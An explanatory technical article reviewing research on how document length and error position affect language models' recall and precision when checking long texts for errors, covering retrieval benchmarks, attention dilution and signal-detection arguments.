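# How Input Length and Error Position Affect Language Models' Ability to Find Errors

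## What it means to find an error in a long text

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an inconsistency with a financial report that gives "free cash" for fiscal year 2023 as $32,813,163 in the running text and $38,813,163 in a table. If fifty pages separated the two, someone who checked each page on its own would miss the error, because neither figure looks wrong by itself. To catch it, a reader would have to remember the sentence on reaching the table, or go back to look for it.

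People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for much of this checking. The models catch many errors, but they tend to miss more as the text gets longer, and their chance of catching a given error depends partly on its position. Both effects are easy to mismeasure, mostly because "finding an error" can mean several things and long texts differ from short ones in more than length.

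### Tokens, context length and critics

A language model reads text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Context length is the number of tokens a model has to read at once. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including its reply. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages, so the fifty pages in the example are about 20,000 tokens.

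Most documents now easily fit in a model's context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of one of the company's 2026 models, lists an input limit of 922,000 tokens, or roughly 2,300 pages on the same scale. But a model won't necessarily read a document carefully just because it fits. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. *Context Rot*, by the database company Chroma, found that 18 models performed less reliably as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks.

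A critic is a language model that finds and describes flaws in a text, a program or a record of work. Critics are in demand because people have too little time to read everything that needs checking. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in one kind of financial report takes four hours on average, and that large teams can spend weeks on a single 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with the regulator. Models are also producing more text that needs checking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a promotional product page, describes a model that works for days, coordinates hundreds of subagents and builds reports that could take a week of effort. Few people will read all of that output closely, which is one reason plans for overseeing AI systems include critics.

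### Four tasks under one name

Detecting an error means saying whether a text contains one. Detection is easy to score but also easy to pass by luck, because a critic that always answers "yes" never misses a flawed text.

To locate an error, a model must show where it is as well as say that the text contains one. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, asked six models whether a source file contained a particular type of security bug, and had them copy out the faulty line. A "yes" counted as correct only if that line was among those programmers had changed when they fixed the bug. This requirement matters because a judge can reject a flawed text for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, criticize research on AI oversight for mostly scoring the yes-or-no verdict and paying far less attention to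 whether the judge identified the real problem.

In a listing task, the model must report every error in the text. Lovering and colleagues had experts insert one inconsistency into each of several hundred professional documents, but those documents already contained errors that nobody knew about. They chose the listing task because a model allowed only one answer might report one of those existing errors and score zero.

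Choosing the better of two texts may not require finding an error, since a general impression of quality can be enough. Grading has the same weakness as a test of finding errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) put a different error into each of seven copies of a finished project and had several models grade every copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95%. The only error that lowered the grade substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as data from the US Geological Survey. A headline finding that contradicted the project's actual result made no great difference, and neither did a test script that tested nothing. The graders may have missed these errors, or noticed them and thought them minor, and the grade alone is not enough to tell which.

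### Recall, precision, F1 and false positives

Suppose a document contains 10 errors, and a critic makes 8 reports, of which 6 are right.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are real errors: 6 out of 8, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a critic can't earn a good F1 by flagging everything. It also cannot fall outside their range, so a reported F1 that does must be a mistake. In tests by Lovering and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 used this rule to catch an error in a research paper that reported an F1 of 63.66 with a precision of 43.24 and a recall of 48.07.

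Reviewers with the same F1 score can differ greatly in recall and precision. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese financial documents with inserted errors. For errors of general knowledge, such as a date of April 31, OpenAI's GPT-4o had 79% recall and 39% precision, while the human baseline had 61% recall and 83% precision. People had the higher F1, 70% to 52%, although the model found more of the errors. Whether higher recall or higher precision is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how long it takes to dismiss a false report.

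Some false reports have no basis in the text. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, inserted typos, reversed meanings and absurd phrases into academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 50% of the errors when given one paper at a time, but only 2.8% when given a large batch. In the large batch, it also reported a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers.

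The false positive rate is the share of error-free texts, or of error-free passages, that the critic flags. Readers need to know which unit a rate uses, because a low rate per passage can mean a high rate per text. If the document in the worked example has 210 passages, 10 of them with an error each, and the two wrong reports fall on two of the 200 clean ones, the rate is 1% per passage. If every clean passage carries an independent 1% risk, the critic will make at least one false report in 18% of clean texts with 20 passages and 87% of clean texts with 200.

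Precision and recall also don't directly show how often a model flags files that don't have the bug. Sovrano and colleagues tested each model on vulnerable files and on the same files after repair. For path traversal, a bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, GPT-4 Turbo had 60% recall and 39% precision. Those figures and the published accuracy imply that it flagged about 100 of the 105 repaired files. It often pointed to the right line when there was a bug, but its answer that a file had a bug was almost no use for telling whether the file had one.

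### Planted errors and natural errors

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the errors in a text, and the surest way to have one is for experimenters to insert the errors themselves. They then know the location and nature of each of these planted errors. Natural errors are those the original author made.

Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in any sizeable document. Lovering and colleagues checked 196 of GPT-5's reports on 50 computational linguistics papers and judged 136 to be genuine inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Scoring against only the known errors would have counted all 136 as false alarms. Such reports are also hard to judge. The financial experts who graded the model's other reports agreed on only 59% of them before discussing them. Papers about error detection contain natural errors too. For example, Sovrano and colleagues count a "yes"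 that names the wrong line as a false alarm in one paragraph and as a missed bug in the next, though their results fit the second rule.

Planting an error can also leave traces unrelated to the error's substance. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests models on checking worksheets of medical physics calculations. Some of its planted errors omit a factor and the text that goes with it, which makes the worksheet shorter. A rule that flags any worksheet shorter than 99% of the correct ones for its type would catch 38% of the planted errors without checking any physics, with at most 2% false alarms for any type. A model sees one worksheet at a time and could use this clue only if it knew the usual length, so the clue may not have mattered much, but the scores would not show whether it did.

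The experimenters also decide how hard the errors are. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, used a model to screen out any planted error that a reviewing model would probably spot more than about 20% of the time. Low scores on the remaining errors are partly due to this filter. Planted errors aren't necessarily harder to find than natural ones, however. GPT-5 recovered 64% of the inconsistencies that Lovering and colleagues had planted, while the best recall on a separate set of reports, with natural errors found by analysts, was between 7% and 11%. Most of those natural errors involved long tables, so the gap reflects the type of error as well as its origin.

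### Controlled tests and observational comparisons

The simplest way to study length is to collect short and long texts and compare the scores, which is an observational comparison. He et al. conclude from such a comparison that longer documents significantly degrade performance. The best F1 that any model reached was 58% on stock research reports and 60% on industry research reports, both of which are short. On the three longest kinds of document, company bylaws and two sorts of prospectus, the best F1 was between 10% and 17%.

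That may well be true, but these scores can't establish it, because the documents differed in more than length. A bond prospectus is a different kind of writing from a research report, and He and colleagues also varied the errors they planted. Contracts and legal documents got conflicting clauses and wrong legal references, while research reports got bad calculations and units. Regulatory documents were an exception to the pattern, with an F1 of 50% despite their length. The suggested explanation is that the models had seen similar regulations in training. If so, familiarity varied along with length.

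Even when difficulty is held equal, scores can fall as a document gets longer. Suppose the document in the worked example were ten times longer, with the same 10 errors among 2,100 passages. If the critic still found 6 of them and still flagged 1% of clean passages, it would make 21 false reports instead of 2. Precision would drop from 75% to 22% and F1 from 67% to 32%. The critic would be no worse at judging any single passage, but it would have many more clean passages to flag by mistake.

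If the number of errors grows with the text, recall can fall instead. A critic that tends to stop after five reports can find every error in a text with five errors but at most a tenth of the errors in a text with fifty.

Statistical adjustment helps with some of this. Lovering and colleagues adjusted for each document's source and the type of inconsistency, and still found lower scores on longer inputs. They call the link "correlative, not causal", which seems right, since a regression can only adjust for recorded differences.

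A controlled test changes only the length of the text or the position of the error. Sovrano and colleagues ran one after first studying 794 real vulnerable files, in which detection fell with file size and with the depth of the bug. Most of those files were short, most bugs lay within the first 10,000 characters, and a short file has no room for a deep bug, so size and position were confounded. They therefore took five bugs of each of three types, isolated the faulty code in a block of about 500 characters, and moved it in 500-character steps through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. Other code from the same file or project filled the remaining space.

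Detection still fell as files got longer and as bugs appeared deeper in them. This is much better evidence than the real files could give, but it rests on 15 bugs instead of 794, and on files that no programmer wrote in that form. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models, but the same design can be used to test them.

### Absolute and relative position

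An error's absolute position is the amount of text before it, and its relative position is the fraction of the text before it. If one of those bugs comes after the first 3,500 characters of a file, its absolute position is the same whether the file has 4,000 characters or 25,000. Its relative position is 88% in the shorter file and 14% in the longer one.

Researchers use both measures. Sovrano and colleagues counted the characters before the bug. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which tested finding facts rather than errors, placed the facts at relative depths from 10% to 100% and also varied the length of the text. A fact at 50% depth is 50,000 tokens into a text of 100,000 tokens, but 500,000 tokens into a text of a million. The claim that models miss errors "late in the text" could therefore mean that they do badly after a certain amount of text, or that they miss errors in the final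 part of a text whatever its length. Only a test that varies length and position separately can distinguish these explanations.

A contradiction has no single position. The sentence about free cash and the table fifty pages later are both evidence spans, passages that a reader must see to know that something is wrong. Lovering and colleagues mark the span where someone reading in order could first detect the problem, here the figure in the table, and also record the earlier evidence. They did not deliberately vary position, and the evidence in their documents is on average 30% of the way through, so their scores are of little use for judging how well models find errors near the end.

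## Finding a fact compared with finding an error

Much of what researchers know about how models handle long inputs comes from retrieval tests, in which a model answers a question using a fact somewhere in a long text. These tests are easy to score because, as with planted errors, the experimenters know the right answer. A model looking for errors needs retrieval too, since it can't spot a contradiction between two figures if it can't retrieve one of them. But retrieval is only part of finding errors, and it is the part at which models have improved most visibly.

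### Lost in the middle

In 2023, models that could read tens of thousands of tokens were new, and it was unclear how well they used such long inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The other passages, which a search system picked for their relevance to the question, were on topic but didn't answer it. The researchers moved the passage with the answer up or down the list and kept the rest of the task the same.

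Given 20 passages (about 2,950 tokens), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The score for the tenth position was lower than the 56.1% the model achieved from memory, with no passages at all.

The full results in *Lost in the Middle* also show that longer inputs lowered scores more when the useful passage was not at the start. When that passage came first, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window fell from 76.9% with 10 passages to 73.4% with 30. When it was near the middle, the score fell from 61.0% to 50.9%.

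Not every model has shown the U shape. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was in a list of 20, and Meta's smallest Llama-2 models did better only when it was at the end. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best on facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better in the middle than at the start. Error detection doesn't always follow a U either. In Sovrano and colleagues' tests on code files, models detected bugs less often the deeper they were in the file.

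In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the lowest score in the experiment was 45.6%. When they put the identifier in question before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect.

The reason is probably that these models can use only earlier tokens when they process a given one. If the question comes after the list, the model processes every pair without any information about which one will matter. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, however, so giving the model the target in advance was enough for exact matching but not for questions that required some understanding.

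### Needles in haystacks

Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, also from 2023, became the standard way to check a long context window. The experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that the needle answers. The experimenter then repeats this with many text lengths and needle depths to map where the model fails.

Newer models soon scored almost perfectly, but as Chroma points out, the test mostly measures word matching. In one of Chroma's own examples, the question is about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the needle is a sentence stating that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. Because the two share so much wording, a model could find the needle with little understanding of either.

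A harder variant called NoLiMa removes most of this help. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. No word in the question leads to that sentence, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores on NoLiMa drop significantly as the text gets longer.

### The same task in a longer text

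Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, came closer to testing error detection by requiring the model to use two facts instead of one. In one of their three tasks, one paragraph says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another says that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. They wrote 300 such problems and padded each to lengths between about 250 and 3,000 tokens.

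Average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68% as the input grew to 3,000 tokens, which is only seven or eight pages. Most models were more accurate when the two key paragraphs were next to each other than when other text separated them. Padding from unrelated books usually reduced accuracy more than padding that resembled the key paragraphs, although Levy and colleagues had expected the unrelated text to be easy to ignore.

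In one condition, the padding consisted only of repeated copies of the two key paragraphs. Accuracy still fell as the input got longer, even though there was no irrelevant text to search through. The drop was smaller for the two OpenAI models. Difficulty with searching therefore can't fully explain the decline. Another possible cause is attention dilution, the spreading of a model's attention over more tokens.

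Some models also answered "False" more often as the inputs grew, although half the correct answers were "True". A critic that similarly shifted toward answering "no error" would have lower recall on long texts, even if its ability to recognize errors stayed the same. Other responses were neither "True" nor "False", despite the instruction to choose one, and often stated that the text contained too little information.

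Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy, but it narrowed the gap between short and long inputs only for GPT-4. The models often left one of the key facts out of their written reasoning, more often when the text was longer.

These models are now old, and 3,000 tokens is a very short input for current ones. Chroma's test of 18 models from 2025 better shows whether newer models still have the problem. Chroma kept each question and needle the same while changing the amount of surrounding text, and tested eight lengths and 11 needle positions. It also wrote eight needles for each question, some close to the question in meaning and some distant, and measured how close each one was with software that turns sentences into vectors.

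On short inputs, the better models did well on all of the needles. As the inputs grew longer, performance fell faster for needles that were less similar to the question. These needles weren't too hard in themselves, because the same models had found them in short inputs. Needle position made no notable difference in this test, which suggests that the U-shaped effect of position had faded for simple retrieval while the effect of length remained.

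Chroma then added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question, such as one about the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the harm grew with input length. Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text than with the original essays. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it is a concern for critics, which usually read coherent prose. Chroma sells retrieval software and so benefits from the conclusion that long inputs are unreliable, but it published its code, so others can rerun the tests.

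### When the surrounding text resembles the target

The largest recent drop in accuracy in the middle of a text comes from a test of reasoning. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a grade-school math problem either at the end or in the middle of a long filler text and asked nine models to solve it. At 64,000 tokens, or about 160 pages, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle.

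That result depends heavily on the filler, which consisted of other math problems with worked solutions. When the filler was news and Wikipedia prose, the same model solved 98% of problems placed at the end and 100% of those placed in the middle. When the problem was in the middle of the math filler, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

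In the shortest texts with worked solutions, every wrong answer from one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, was the answer to the last filler problem. The model seems to have solved that problem, or copied its answer, instead of solving the target problem. This differs from being unable to find or use a passage, and Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions may describe some of their results better than position does. When they put a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models scored within four points of their normal end-of-text scores.

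Newer models did much better with solved problems as filler, but all of them still lost accuracy when the filler problems came without solutions. The table gives the percentage of target problems solved at 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Solved filler: end | Solved filler: middle | Unsolved filler: end | Unsolved filler: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | 96 | 8 | 98 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 |
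| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but a fall from 96% to 8% is far too large for that. A second sample of problems gave 12% instead of 8%.

When a model checks for errors, the text surrounding the target matters more than the headline number. A wrong calculation in an engineering report or a bug in a program usually sits among many similar calculations or lines of code. Tests that hide a target in unrelated prose may therefore make long documents look easier to check than they are.

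### Retrieval scores in late 2026

Plain retrieval has improved very quickly. A common test is MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The version with eight such requests is hard because the model has to count them to find the right one.

The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on that version with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a score of 96.3% for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

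A model can now pick one passage out of eight near-copies in a text of well over a thousand pages. This would have seemed far off when Liu and colleagues tested models on lists of 20 short passages. The best models now have so little trouble retrieving a clearly specified passage that retrieval failures are probably a minor cause of the errors they miss.

Models have also become better at reasoning over long inputs, but they still do worse as the input grows. In GraphWalks, the text is a list of links between meaningless codes, and the model has to follow the links outward from a starting code. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On a simpler GraphWalks task, which asks only for the codes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5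 at a million tokens. GraphWalks doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer text also contains a larger network, which makes the problem harder.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) avoids this difficulty by giving models the same math problems in different contexts. On a set of olympiad-style problems, four recent models scored between 9% and 15% lower when other material accompanied the problem. They also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average. This could matter a great deal for checking, since recognizing an error often takes several steps of reasoning that the instruction doesn't spell out.

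Developers often don't publish results that would show where in a text their models fail. Zhang and colleagues searched the launch documents of the four newer models in the table above for seven well-known families of long-context tests. None appeared in the main results tables, which listed scores for coding and agent tasks instead.

### Why finding an error is a different job

A retrieval question describes what the model should find. If someone asks when a contract expires, the model can look for a contract and a date and ignore everything else. The instruction "find any errors in this document" doesn't narrow the search. Putting the request before the text worked very well for the random identifiers, but here it only tells the model what kind of task to do, not which words to look for.

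An error also tends to share no distinctive words with the instruction. In the financial report of Lovering and colleagues, the wrong figure for free cash looks like any other figure in the table. In Chroma's terms, such an error is a needle with very low similarity to the question, and models' ability to find those needles declined fastest as the text grew. The comparison is loose, because Chroma's least similar needles still answered a specific question, while a critic may have even less information about what to look for.

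Models can notice some errors without a question to guide them. Chroma asked models to copy out a long run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Although nobody had asked it to look for differences, Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped to remark that one word differed from the rest, typically in runs of 2,500 words or more. Typos and absurd sentences may also stand out because they clash with the text right next to them, a clue that is missing when an error fits its surroundings.

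To recognize that kind of error, a critic has to compare the passage with something else. Sometimes general knowledge is enough, as with the date of April 31 that He and colleagues planted. To find a contradiction, the critic needs a second passage. The models that Levy and colleagues tested also had to use two separated facts, but they were given a question that named the people to compare, while a critic must first realize that two passages are worth comparing.

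Omissions are even harder to treat as retrieval, because a missing step or safety warning isn't anywhere in the text. Chroma says that performance also falls as the input gets longer on AbsenceBench, a test in which models have to recognize that a piece of text is missing.

Finally, a model can stop searching for a fact once it finds it, but a model searching for errors has to judge the whole document, whether or not it has already found one. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task, in which models had to pick out every social media post that showed signs of depression. With 20,000 posts, half of them positive, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%, about what random guessing would give.

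GPT-5's precision still stayed at about 95%. With equal numbers of positive and negative posts, those figures imply that it found at most about 6% of the posts it should have listed. This is weak evidence about how well the model reads, because a full answer would have been a list of 10,000 numbers, and a model may cut such a list short even if it understands the posts. Also, the prompt printed for this task is the one for sorting math problems, apparently by mistake.

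This problem usually doesn't show up in retrieval tests, because the text always contains the fact the model is asked to find. In another of Chroma's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that a chat history of about 113,000 tokens didn't give the dates it needed, although they were there. The experimenters could mark that answer wrong at once. If a critic makes the same mistake, it reports that it found no errors, which is also the correct report for a clean document.

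### One sentence, three questions

Suppose page 12 of a 100-page maintenance report says that an inspector found a leak on March 9. Page 90 says, "The crew replaced the pump on March 14, eleven days after the leak." March 14 is five days after March 9, so if both pages refer to the same leak, one of the figures is wrong.

In a retrieval test, a model might be asked when the crew replaced the pump. The question shares "crew", "replaced" and "pump" with the sentence on page 90, and the answer is March 14. A model can get this right every time without detecting that "eleven days" is a mistake.

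A harder question would be whether the crew replaced the pump eleven days after the leak. The model must also find the date on page 12 and subtract one date from the other. Levy and colleagues set roughly this kind of task. It is harder than retrieval, but the question still includes both events and the claim to check.

A critic's only instruction is to list any errors in the report. If the report has 2,000 sentences, there are about two million pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. Rather than check every pair, a good reader would keep a running record of dates and events and check each new sentence against it. But the critic has to keep track of the leak, and do the subtraction when it reaches page 90, without being told to, even though the sentence there reads well on its own.

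The critic also has to look for evidence that the sentence is correct before calling it an error. Eleven days before March 14 is March 3, so the sentence may be correct if page 40 describes an earlier leak on that date.

Asking the same model all three questions about the same report would show where it fails. If it gives the right date and correctly rejects the claim of eleven days but leaves the error out of its list, it can find the facts and compare them. It fails because it doesn't compare them unprompted, which better retrieval wouldn't fix.

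### What a retrieval score says about a critic

A poor retrieval score at a given input length is a good reason to distrust a critic at that length. If a model often fails to return a passage that the question describes, it will probably also fail to connect that passage with another one. Gemini 3 Pro's retrieval score of 24.5% at a million tokens may help explain why its recall fell sharply when Parekh and colleagues gave it a large batch of papers, but that depends on how long the batch was.

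A high retrieval score rules out that explanation but not the others. Suppose a model correctly returns any passage named in a question 96% of the time. If failures are independent, it can retrieve both halves of a contradiction 92% of the time. Its recall would then be 92% if it made every necessary comparison and judged each one correctly. If it made only half of the comparisons and judged those correctly, its recall would be 46%, while its retrieval score would still be 96%.

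A retrieval score is also a poor measure of precision. A model can be excellent at finding the sentence about the pump and still report dozens of correct sentences as errors. If every question in a test has an answer in the text, the test doesn't measure whether the model leaves correct passages alone.

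## Why models report fewer errors in longer texts

A model that can return any passage on request may still report fewer errors when it checks a whole document at once than when it checks the same document in pieces. One explanation is that the model spreads its attention too thinly over a long text to notice an error. Another is that it becomes more cautious about reporting errors, because every extra page is another chance to raise a false alarm. A third, simpler explanation is that the model writes a report of roughly the usual length, however many errors there are.

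All three explanations predict lower recall in longer texts, so a drop in recall isn't enough to determine which is responsible. They differ in their other predictions and in how well they fit the text lengths at which models miss errors.

### Diluted attention

As a language model processes a token, it scores the tokens it has read so far for relevance, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model computes next. The conversion, known as softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

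Suppose one of n tokens is relevant and has a score of s, while all the others have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

w = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

If s is 10, e^s is about 22,000, and the token's weight is about 96% in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% at 100,000 and 2% at a million. The weight falls because far more tokens share the total weight of 100%, while the token's score stays the same. These figures are only an illustration, because the score of 10 is arbitrary and the other tokens' scores vary in a real model.

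*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the score has to rise with the logarithm of the length for the weight to stay the same. In the example, the score would have to rise from 10 to about 17 to keep a weight of 96% at a million tokens. A longer text is also more likely to contain an irrelevant token that gets a high score by coincidence. A second token with a score of 10 would reduce the weight as much as 22,000 tokens with a score of 0.

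Real models can partly avoid this. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own scores and weights, so a passage may only need a large weight in one head for later layers to use it. A small weight may also be enough. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a layer can cancel out what the irrelevant tokens contribute and scale up what remains, so dilution need not affect the final prediction. Developers can also multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, which increases the relevant token's advantage as the number of competing tokens grows. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for the whole model isn't enough, because heads differ in how much scaling they need.

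Models that look for errors probably benefit less from these ways around the problem than models that answer questions. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) finds that attention works well when a head has to pick out only a small fraction of the text, and less well when it has to pick out more. A small fraction is enough to answer a question about a single fact, but a model looking for errors can't rule out any passage in advance.

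### What tests of dilution have found

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for dilution in a small model they had trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that best answered a query. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens), the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 91% to 1%. On web search queries, the model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

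With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the model named it for 18.8%. A results table gives figures near 100% for what seems to be the same measure, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size raised the success rate at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, although the right document still got only about 2% of the layer's attention. Changing the attention weights partly repaired the failure, which is good evidence that dilution caused part of it.

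Diluted attention was only part of the cause, however. For comparison, Gollapudi and colleagues built a conventional search system from the same base model. It scores each document separately, so other documents can't dilute its attention. Its success rate still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, probably because the larger collections contained more documents that nearly answered the query.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of competing statements more directly. The test hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was right at least 96% of the time even with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words. When statements about other secret codes replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more.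 Across five small models, attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance fell, while length explained at most 8%.

The second half of that result is weaker than it looks, because some of the competing statements gave a different code for the same river. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such statements on average, so the question had no single right answer and even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% or higher when the competing statements were all about other things. The experiment shows that neutral text has little effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that models misread a clear statement because similar ones surround it. Liu recommends resolving conflicting statements before giving the text to the model. This may help with answering questions, but in a document under review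 the conflicting statements are often the errors that the critic is supposed to find.

Length may also hurt performance for reasons other than dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between a problem and the question about it, then masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters still lost 21 points on a multiple-choice exam. Dilution can't explain this drop, because the masked tokens received no attention.

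Liu reproduced the effect in two other models but disputes what it means. In the test with the secret codes, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a large gap in the tokens' position numbers. Models don't encounter such gaps in training, so the gap may have caused the drop.

That objection doesn't explain all the results. Du and colleagues also used visible blank space as filler, and accuracy fell by up to 20% even when they put all of it before the problem, leaving no gap between problem and question. But blank space may do harm apart from the length it adds. In Liu's tests, about 4,000 tokens of it cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's exam score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral filler cut it only to 57.5%. Stronger models' scores fell less, with GPT-4o losing one point on the exam with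 30,000 tokens of blank space. It is unclear whether length by itself still harms reasoning in the best models, and these experiments give little reason to expect a large effect at a few thousand tokens.

### The burden of search

Even if a critic reads every passage of a long document as well as it would read that passage alone, a low rate of false alarms per passage adds up to many across the document. To avoid that, the critic has to require stronger evidence before it reports anything, so it misses errors that it would have reported in a short text.

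Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a way to calculate the cost. Imagine that the critic assigns each passage a level of suspicion. For clean passages, the levels form a bell curve around 0. For passages with an error, they form an equally wide bell curve around a higher value, d′ (read "d-prime"). The critic reports every passage whose suspicion exceeds some threshold. If it is to keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the document at about α, then each of the n passages can have a chance of only α/n. The resulting recall is

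recall ≈ Φ(d′ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α/n))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse, the point below which a given share lies. The inner term, Φ⁻¹(1 − α/n), is the threshold. It rises as n grows, and recall is the chance that a flawed passage still exceeds it. With d′ = 3 and α = 2%, the formula gives these values:

| Passages in the document | False alarm rate allowed per passage | Recall |
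|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 13% |

The critic is as good at telling flawed passages from clean ones in the last row as in the first. To keep a recall of 83% with 1,000 passages, it would have to become much better, raising its d′ from 3 to about 5. Like the attention example, this is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes neat bell curves and independent passages, and nobody has shown that language models set their thresholds this way.

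If models apply a stricter threshold for reporting errors in longer texts, the number of false alarms per page should fall as documents get longer. Telling the critic to report errors at lower confidence should also recover much of the lost recall, since it detected those errors but did not report them. If dilution instead leaves the critic unable to tell flawed passages from clean ones, a lower threshold will mostly add false alarms.

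Some evidence suggests that critics don't become strict enough in longer documents to keep false alarms per document constant. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six automatic metrics that score translations, four of which are language models that list errors. The researchers took professional translations from English into ten languages and treated them as free of errors. They scored the first segment of each document (a sentence or two), then the first two segments, and so on up to five. Because every added segment was treated as correct, the scores should have stayed the same.

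All six metrics scored five-segment texts lower on average than single segments, in every language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by between 1.8 and 8.6 points on a 100-point scale where each minor error takes off 4 points, so the largest drop equals about two more false minor errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe this as a bias against length, but a constant rate of false alarms per sentence would also lower the score as the text grew, even if the models were no harsher toward longer passages.

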